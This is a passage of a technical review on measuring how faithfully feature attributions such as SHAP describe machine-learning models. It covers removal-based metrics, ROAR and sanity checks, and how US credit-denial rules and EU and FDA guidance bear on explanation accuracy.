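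where $M$ is the number of models and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features' importance. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. This test is essential, because averages over a finite number of models almost never come out exactly equal.

Averaging 25 models isn't always enough to order two features reliably. To order them correctly 95% of the time, the analyst needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ estimates. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so this pair needs about 120 models. With averages of 25 models, the order of the pair still flipped 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they probably had no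 second average to compare with the first. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%, which is a large improvement but still above the rate of less than 1% that they claim in their summary.

Averaging also changes what the scores measure. For the models $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_2$, averaging the interventional scores gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease should prefer this tie to either model's ranking, since the data don't favour one feature over the other. But if a hospital has deployed $f = x_1$, the tie is wrong for its model, which doesn't use $x_2$. Under the theorem's definition of faithfulness, a tie is unfaithful to every model that gives one of the features more importance. Caraker and colleagues can report "zero unfaithfulness" for ties only because they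 switch to a measure that counts a pair as an error when the ranking puts the two features in the wrong order, which a tie never does.

The same distinction weakens their claim that audits for proxy discrimination, where a feature stands in for a protected characteristic, are no better than a coin toss when features are collinear. If one training run produces a model that relies on postcode and another produces a model that relies on income, two auditors who report this correctly will disagree, but each will be right about the model they audited. Their reports differ because chance during training led the models to rely on different features. An auditor of the deployed model needs to know which feature that model relies on, and an average over 25 models that the lender never used would hide this.

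An attribution can therefore be entirely faithful to a fixed model and still change when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, and that a fixed pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. But the developer can't present that ranking as a fact about the data or about the next version of the model. In their simulation of a lender with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants had a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models produced it. Each reason could be true of its own model, but an applicant couldn't learn from any of them what will count against them in the lender's next model.

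## What can be measured when there is no ground truth?

A lender checking attributions for its deployed model has no hand-set weights or planted shortcut to compare them with. It can still change an applicant's data, rerun the model and see whether the output moves as the attribution implies. Most faithfulness scores for real models come from tests of this kind. The tests differ in what the evaluator removes and how they summarise the model's response.

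### Scores from removing features

Let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation names as important. Let $x_R$ be the input with only those features kept, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input with only those features removed. DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark for text models (2020) uses two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

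High comprehensiveness means the model's output depended on the named features. Sufficiency close to zero means those features alone were enough to produce the output.

Deletion curves test a whole ranking instead of a single set:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked features with an uninformative value, such as the average colour of the images, and record the model's output.
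3. Continue down the ranking, plot the output against the number of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for a common variant, the area over the perturbation curve:

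$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $L$ is the total number of removals. The evaluator averages the result over many inputs. Some evaluators also remove the lowest-ranked features first, in which case the output should fall slowly.

Two further metrics test the sizes of the scores. Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed, removes random sets $S$ of features and correlates each set's total score with the fall in output:

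$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

The faithfulness estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola does the same with one feature at a time. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is a squared error:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input. Doubling every score leaves the correlation as it was but usually changes the infidelity. The formula also treats $\phi$ as a list of slopes. An evaluator who wants to test contributions, such as SHAP values, must first divide each one by the feature's distance from its baseline.

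### Perfect by one score, worthless by the other

Suppose a model has two features, each either on (1) or off (0). Both are on, and an explanation includes only $x_1$. Removing a feature means switching it off.

| Explanation: $x_1$ | Output with only $x_1$ kept | Sufficiency | Output with $x_1$ removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 1 | 0 (perfect) | 1 | 0 (worst) |
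| Model: $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 1 (worst) | 0 | 1 (perfect) |

Feature $x_1$ is sufficient but not necessary for the output in the OR model, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND model. The scores conflict because they test different claims, and Shanklin and colleagues explain disagreement among faithfulness criteria the same way. Naming both features would satisfy both scores in both models. But naming every feature does so in any model whose output falls to zero on a blank input, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same size.

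The score from a deletion curve depends on the model as well as the feature ranking. As the two features are deleted, the outputs are 1, 1, 0 for OR and 1, 0, 0 for AND, whichever feature is deleted first. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is therefore 1/3 for OR and 2/3 for AND under any ranking. This means an AOPC of 0.33 may be the best possible score for one model and a poor score for another.

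Infidelity depends on which features the evaluator removes. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for each feature in both the OR and AND models. If the evaluator removes $x_1$, $x_2$ or both with equal probability, these values have an infidelity of 0.17. Scores of 1/3 each for OR and 2/3 each for AND would reduce it to 0.11. If the evaluator always removes both features, the Shapley values have zero infidelity.

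### Inputs the model has never seen

All these scores depend on the assumption that the output falls because the model has lost information, but it may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%, which suggests that most of the information was still there even though the original network could not use it.

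Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

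Retraining removes the problem of strange inputs, but it produces a different network from the one the attributions describe. Suppose a deployed model computes $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. A faithful attribution assigns the importance to $x_1$. When the evaluator removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model learns to use $x_2$, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and recommend removing different proportions of the input so that the drop appears once all the copies are gone.

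The same difficulty affects the example that "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" uses to validate ROAR. The data had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and the ranking placed the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these 12 were removed. With retraining, it held up until the informative features started to be removed. The paper counts the early fall as a failure of the test without retraining. But all 16 features share a common noise term, so the 12 are suppressors that a linear model uses to cancel noise in the other four. Accuracy fell because the original model relied on the 12. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information about the label, but not which ones the original model used.

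Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also favours compact masks, whether or not they are faithful. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three sets of images, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. Some of the improvement could be legitimate, since averaging neighbouring pixels may cancel noise in a map and make its ranking more accurate. But noise reduction can't explain their results with two random masks on bird photographs, neither of which contained any information about a network. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels and 28% accurate when half was removed as a single rectangle, which ROAR counts as the better result.

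A retrained network can also recognise an object from the outline of the removed area, such as a bird from a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leak of information can strongly distort the scores, and proposes a test called ROAD, which fills the hole with noisy estimates based on nearby pixels. Blurring improved the ROAD results too, in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

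Researchers now often report several tests together. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to ordinary insertion and deletion, measures how much its maps overlap with object outlines, and presents the results together as evidence of better faithfulness. The overlap adds little to that case because matching an object's outline is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

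### Scrambling the weights

A different kind of check alters the model instead of the input. If an attribution map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps from before and after. A companion test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), evaluators usually compare maps using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity, and the maps from Guided Backprop, among other methods, hardly depended on the weights.

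Requiring a method's scores to change when the model's weights change is a weak test. It can detect a method that doesn't use the weights, but not one that uses them incorrectly. For the model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes whenever the weights do. A faulty program that returned $(w_2, w_1)$ would also pass, although it gives each feature the other's score.

Failing the check is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the check on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, the maps of trained networks highlight the relevant object and differ clearly from those of random networks, and both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient pass. When an image contains a single object, the maps of trained and random networks may both show that object's edges,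 so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. Evaluators should therefore use a task in which different networks ought to produce different maps.

### Testing the metrics

Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychology to examine two metrics, AOPC and the faithfulness estimate. They applied the metrics to four attribution methods and an edge filter that ignores the network, using 10,000 test images and one image classifier with 86% accuracy. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement, is 1 if a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. Analysts often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, with removed pixels replaced by the average colour, and it fell to 0.22 with random colours.

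The order of removal mattered even more. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked first, depending on the replacement colour. Removing the least relevant pixels first put gradient times input last and the edge filter among the best. One cause was that the network's confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the images. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and removing those pixels could hardly raise the output. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order.

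A low α doesn't by itself prove that a metric is faulty, since one method may be more faithful on some images and another on others. But it does mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to the quality of its map for a new image.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that without true explanations, researchers cannot establish that a metric measures faithfulness, but they can check that it behaves consistently. Their software MetaQuantus adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. A metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay the same when the noise is too slight to change the prediction, and its scores should fall when the noise is strong enough to change it. MetaQuantus gives the metric an overall score by averaging four results, each between 0 and 1.

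On ImageNet, a deletion test called pixel flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48. None of the ten metrics reached 1, which is almost impossible on this scale. The overall score averages four results, one of which is the average p-value from a test of whether slight noise shifted the metric's scores. If the noise causes only random ups and downs, p-values average 0.5, which limits even a well-behaved metric to about 0.88 overall.

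Faithfulness correlation scored 0.48 overall, barely above the 0.46 expected from a metric that returned random numbers. With the three attribution methods in this experiment, such a metric would score about 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5 on the four parts. Faithfulness correlation's settings, such as how many features to remove at once, might explain its low score, but a user has no obvious way to choose better ones. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn that researchers can exploit the freedom to choose settings because there is no ground truth to identify the right ones.

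A metric can be consistent and still be wrong, so Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested metrics on models whose explanations they considered known. They trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, whose labels depend on how many of each shape they contain. A tree checks one pixel after another to reach its output, so the explanation for an image consists of the pixels checked, weighted by how well each check separated the training data. The table shows the average scores that four metrics gave these explanations on 2,000 further images. Region perturbation is a version of AOPC that removes patches.

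| Metric | Score the researchers expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to removals that produce unfamiliar images, although region perturbation did no worse on them.

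The expected scores are unrealistic for these metrics. The explanation correctly lists the pixels that the tree checked, but its weights describe the training data, not how much the output changes when a pixel changes. If removal means painting a pixel black, removing a pixel that was already black changes nothing, even if the tree checked it. Region perturbation would score 1 only if the output fell by about one whole unit from the first removal on, and the OR model shows that this need not happen even with a perfect ranking. Infidelity compares attribution scores with changes in output, so weights in other units will produce large errors. The experiment does show that a correct list of pixels can get almost any score on these metrics, and that changing the background can change the score substantially.

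### Hundreds of metrics to choose from

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted more than 360 metrics for explanations into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 metrics. Some assess faithfulness, while others assess properties such as simplicity, stability and computing time. The review found no agreement on which metrics to use, so a developer who tries enough of them can probably find one that favours a preferred method.

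*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form to make such choices visible. Anyone who publishes a metric would state which property it measures, how it responds to its settings and how it correlates with related metrics. When metrics give conflicting results, they would also state which property takes priority for the intended use, and why. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), written for health applications, goes further and excludes metrics that nobody has validated. Because existing metrics all fell short in earlier tests, it concludes that fidelity scores may not yet be reliable enough for practical use.

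### Language models and the number of words kept

In text, deleting words produces broken sentences that a language model may never have met. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed a softer alteration. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise set the word's numerical representation to zero. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the alteration, and $D_0$ the distance when every word is set to zero. The soft version of sufficiency is

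$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

so here a higher score is better. The soft version of comprehensiveness, Soft-NC, keeps each word with probability $1 - s_i$ instead and reports $D/D_0$.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that these scores depend on how large a method's attributions are on average. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so the model's output hardly changes, and the method appears to have found sufficient evidence. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

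$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.04, a target of one half gives $\alpha = 0.5$ and new scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The table shows sufficiency on film reviews for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Value Zeroing blanks out one word at a time inside the network and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

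| Method | Words kept, original test | Original score | Original rank | Controlled score | Controlled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.590 | 3 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 0.551 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 0.585 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 4= | 0.574 | 5 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 4= | 0.568 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 6 | 0.570 | 6 |
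| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 0.603 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 0.592 | 2 |

The original test ranked random scores above six real methods because the random scores kept the most words. Controlling for the number of words kept puts random scores last and moves the two methods that had ranked lowest to the top.

However, the corrected scores are close together, and random scores still beat five of eight real methods at comprehensiveness on the same reviews. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

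Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness across five data sets, but much of its lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40. Without BoolQ, it would fall from first to fourth of nine methods on the Llama model. For each data set, Huang and Chan also tried several numbers of network layers for Grad-ELLM and kept the one that scored best on their metrics, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings. The correction for the number of words is still convincing because it follows from the formula, but the evidence for Grad-ELLM is weaker.

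### Using a removal test alongside a benchmark

Benchmarks test an attribution method on a model whose correct attributions are known, but the method may behave differently on another model. A removal test can run on the deployed model itself. If the training data included the same kind of alteration, as with the missing beaks and tails in FunnyBirds, the model's response is ground truth for a narrow claim about that alteration.

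The evaluator needs reference points to interpret an average score over many inputs. Random rankings and a ranking that ignores the model, such as an edge filter, provide a lower reference point. The highest possible score may be far below 1, so the evaluator can find an upper reference point by running the same test with correct attributions on a benchmark model of similar design. The attributions and the test must also concern the same claim.

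If the method clearly beats the lower reference points on the deployed model, the evaluator has some evidence that its benchmark result carries over. If it doesn't, the fault may lie with the method, the replacement values or the metric, and the evaluator can't use the benchmark score to decide which. Either way, checking the explanation of a particular prediction requires a test on that same input, because the average doesn't show whether any one explanation is right.

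## What do laws and official guidance require of explanations?

A removal test gives a developer a score but doesn't establish what score is good enough. Regulators could set that threshold, and they have the most reason to do so where a model's output decides something important for a person. US lenders have had to explain their refusals since the 1970s, long before SHAP existed, and the rules for those explanations are unusually detailed.

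### Accurate reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since it was amended in 1976, it has also entitled people to a statement of reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise their credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons, so a lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low.

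Congress required lenders to give applicants reasons for their decisions mainly to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their records or correct mistakes in them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives an applicant must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. But the notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

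These rules require explanations to be accurate about the model that made the decision, so it is risky to base a notice on conditional SHAP or on averages over retrained models.

The interpretation forbids both naming a factor that the system didn't score (a false positive) and omitting a principal reason (a miss). It doesn't specify a tolerable rate for either error, or a procedure for measuring how often they occur.

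### Two acceptable methods, two main reasons

The interpretation gives two example methods for selecting reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either, but the interpretation doesn't define that phrase.

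A traditional scorecard adds up separate points for each factor. For such an additive model, the shortfalls are interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed, so choosing between the two methods means choosing the background data. The table shows how this choice can affect a hypothetical applicant.

| Points | Credit history | Card balances | Income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 10 | 25 | 40 | |
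| Average of applicants who just passed | 20 | 36 | 39 | |
| Shortfall | 10 | 11 | −1 | Card balances |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 38 | 45 | |
| Shortfall | 20 | 13 | 5 | Credit history |

Both main reasons are accurate, but they come from different comparisons. So even for the simplest kind of model, a regulator would have to specify the comparison before judging whether a notice is right or wrong. In a model with interactions, a factor has no points of its own, so the lender must also decide how to divide effects that several factors produce together, which neither example covers.

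### What has changed since 2022

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these requirements to complex algorithms. Lenders could not defend an inaccurate notice by arguing that their model was too complicated to understand. An endnote described post-hoc explanations, which include SHAP and LIME, as approximations of a model. It said that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these explanations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

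That is close to requiring a test of faithfulness, although the circular specified no test or pass mark. Its discussion of approximation also covers only part of the problem, because a lender can calculate Shapley values exactly and still choose reasons that don't suit the purpose of the notice. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. Regulation B's commentary on the forms does not allow lenders to simply tick the closest reason on the list.

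In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general reasons: the bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, it is cutting back enforcement, and firms have no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. In the notice, the bureau doesn't dispute either circular's guidance on credit denials, and it calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

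The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation stayed in place, so the duty to give accurate reasons did not change. However, lenders no longer have an explicit statement that they must validate their explanation methods. They may also face less scrutiny, since the bureau announced it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require.

A further change came on 22 April 2026, when the bureau amended Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the three amendments:

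- The regulation no longer recognises disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could be liable for a policy with discriminatory effects even without discriminatory intent.
- The ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate.
- Lenders face new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the government's audit office, lists the same three subjects and gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. None of the three subjects concerns notices to rejected applicants.

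The amendments are now being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, announced a suit on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second suit against the rule. It challenges only the three amendments, so the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the outcome.

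Lenders still may not deliberately treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues point out that notices mainly deter this direct discrimination, and can do so only if they are faithful. Otherwise a lender could reject someone because of a protected characteristic and cite a harmless factor instead.

Better Markets, an advocacy group, objects that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fails to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports this criticism from the group's own statement. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

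### Three choices behind every faithfulness score

Because the interpretation leaves the method open, a lender who wants to validate its notices has to choose a measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues break this decision into three parts. The evaluator chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

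$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution from which the comparisons $\omega$ come, $\ell$ rates the response of the model's score $s$ to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings, for instance by averaging them.

They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve rate responses identically and differ only in which sets of features they remove. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation also differ in how they rate and combine the responses.

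Such choices can change which attribution is judged more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and a score of 20. Resetting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three possible attributions, using only the two top-ranked features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
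|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric. The first perfectly predicts the effect of resetting any one feature but comes last on the other two metrics, because the features interact. Resetting the third and fourth features together lowers the score by 19, although their separate effects are only 2 and 1.

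Although the metrics test different claims, Shanklin and colleagues argue that they share one idea of faithfulness, since all of them are based on the model's responses. The metrics have this in common partly because the framework includes only evaluations that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which involves retraining the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject the shared standard altogether. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rival views are possible and limit their conclusion to the metrics they cover.

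Whichever view is right, a lender has to defend its three choices. Shanklin and colleagues suggest looking for a defence in the question the explanation answers, the rules about what must be disclosed, and the purposes of disclosing it.

### How Wells Fargo researchers select reasons

To try this out, they examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed in 2022. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure works on the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the applicant's predicted probability of default.

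1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds, with the reference profile as the single baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

The grouping also stops near-duplicate features from diluting each other's credit.

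Shanklin and colleagues prove that the last step also maximises a version of faithfulness correlation. For a notice $N$ that names $k$ factors, the quantity is

$$\mathrm{Corr}_D\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Big)$$

where $D$ is a randomly drawn set of factors, $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with those factors reset to the reference, and $s$ is the log-odds. A notice does well if the largest falls occur when many of its named factors are in $D$. With $m$ factors in total, the probability of drawing a particular set is proportional to

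$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors, for example, each single factor and each set of three is twice as likely as each pair. If the bank evaluated its notices with this metric, the notices would always get the best possible score for their length. This would show that the software works, but not that the notices name the right reasons.

The reference profile is one choice that needs a defence. Shanklin and colleagues favour the profile of an applicant who only just qualifies. The lender explains in a notice why it refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the interpretation's two examples uses applicants who only just qualify, and the comparison also shows people where they fell short.

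The procedure allows this, but Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Suppose that profile earns 35, 42 and 66 points on the scorecard above. The applicant's shortfalls are then 25, 17 and 26, so income becomes the main reason, even though the applicant earns more points for income than the typical applicant who just passed.

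There is a strong case that a nearby reference is useful, but the rules less clearly call for one, because the interpretation's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied.

### The correction that the notice leaves out

Interactions between features are harder to treat. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant who has a short credit history and uses a large share of their available credit. Together these add 4 to the log-odds of default, but either one alone adds nothing. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the rest.

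The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, missed payments get 3 and inquiries get 2.5. A notice with two reasons therefore names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If approval required the log-odds to fall by 3.5, correcting utilisation would be enough. If the utilisation figure was wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

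A second rule selects the factors with the largest individual effects. These are history and utilisation, but correcting both achieves no more than correcting one. A third rule selects the pair with the largest combined effect (the notice's comprehensiveness).

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Factors named | Fall from the better single correction | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Missed payments, inquiries | 3 | 5.5 |
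| Largest individual effects | History, utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| Largest combined effect | Missed payments and either history or utilisation | 4 | 7 |

The third rule gives the applicant the most useful pair, but the choice between history and utilisation is arbitrary because they are equally responsible for their joint effect. If both are principal reasons, leaving one out breaches the interpretation.

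Individual effects can also miss a problem entirely, as in the OR model. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, each has an individual effect of zero.

They don't propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking. They conclude that dividing up a total fairly is a reason to use it, that helping applicants find important errors can be a reason against it, and that a lender who uses it should explain why the first consideration should outweigh the second. The argument is conceptual and uses invented numbers, and it doesn't establish how often real notices would change.

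The example also depends on the notice listing fewer than all four factors. The interpretation doesn't discourage a lender from naming four, and doing so would remove the conflict. The conflict remains for models with more factors than a notice can usefully list.

Giving applicants their data would solve part of the problem without ranking the factors. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct inaccuracies. An applicant with a wrong utilisation figure could then find it even if the notice named other factors. But applicants couldn't tell from a long list of correct data which items led to the refusal.

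In 2023, FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. They judged the tools on fidelity to the model and on other criteria, such as whether applicants could use the reasons given, and found that no single tool did best at every regulatory task.

### Requirements outside US lending

The European Union's AI Act also covers credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing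 it along with other duties for high-risk systems.

Neither article sets a minimum score for faithfulness. Article 86 is broader than the US rule in that an explanation of the system's role would have to cover what people did with its output, but it is less explicit about accuracy. An explanation that misdescribes the decision is hardly meaningful. However, a company that tested its explanations only by asking customers whether they were clear would be measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

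In its voluntary document *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for explanations that are meaningful to their audience. It lists "explanation accuracy" as a separate principle, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. NIST does not set a minimum level of accuracy. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers ways of making AI systems explainable to different groups of people.

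In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for medical devices. The principles define explainability by how well a person can understand the logic behind an output, and they include no numerical test of whether the explanation is true.

FDA researchers have proposed something more specific. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, describe a reporting card for the explanations that an AI-based medical device provides. All four researchers work at the FDA, but the proposal is a research paper, not official guidance. The first part of the card describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The second part reports results on four criteria:

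- **Consistency:** whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly.
- **Plausibility:** whether they match what an expert would point to.
- **Fidelity:** whether they match the model's internal mechanisms.
- **Usefulness:** whether they help people do the task better.

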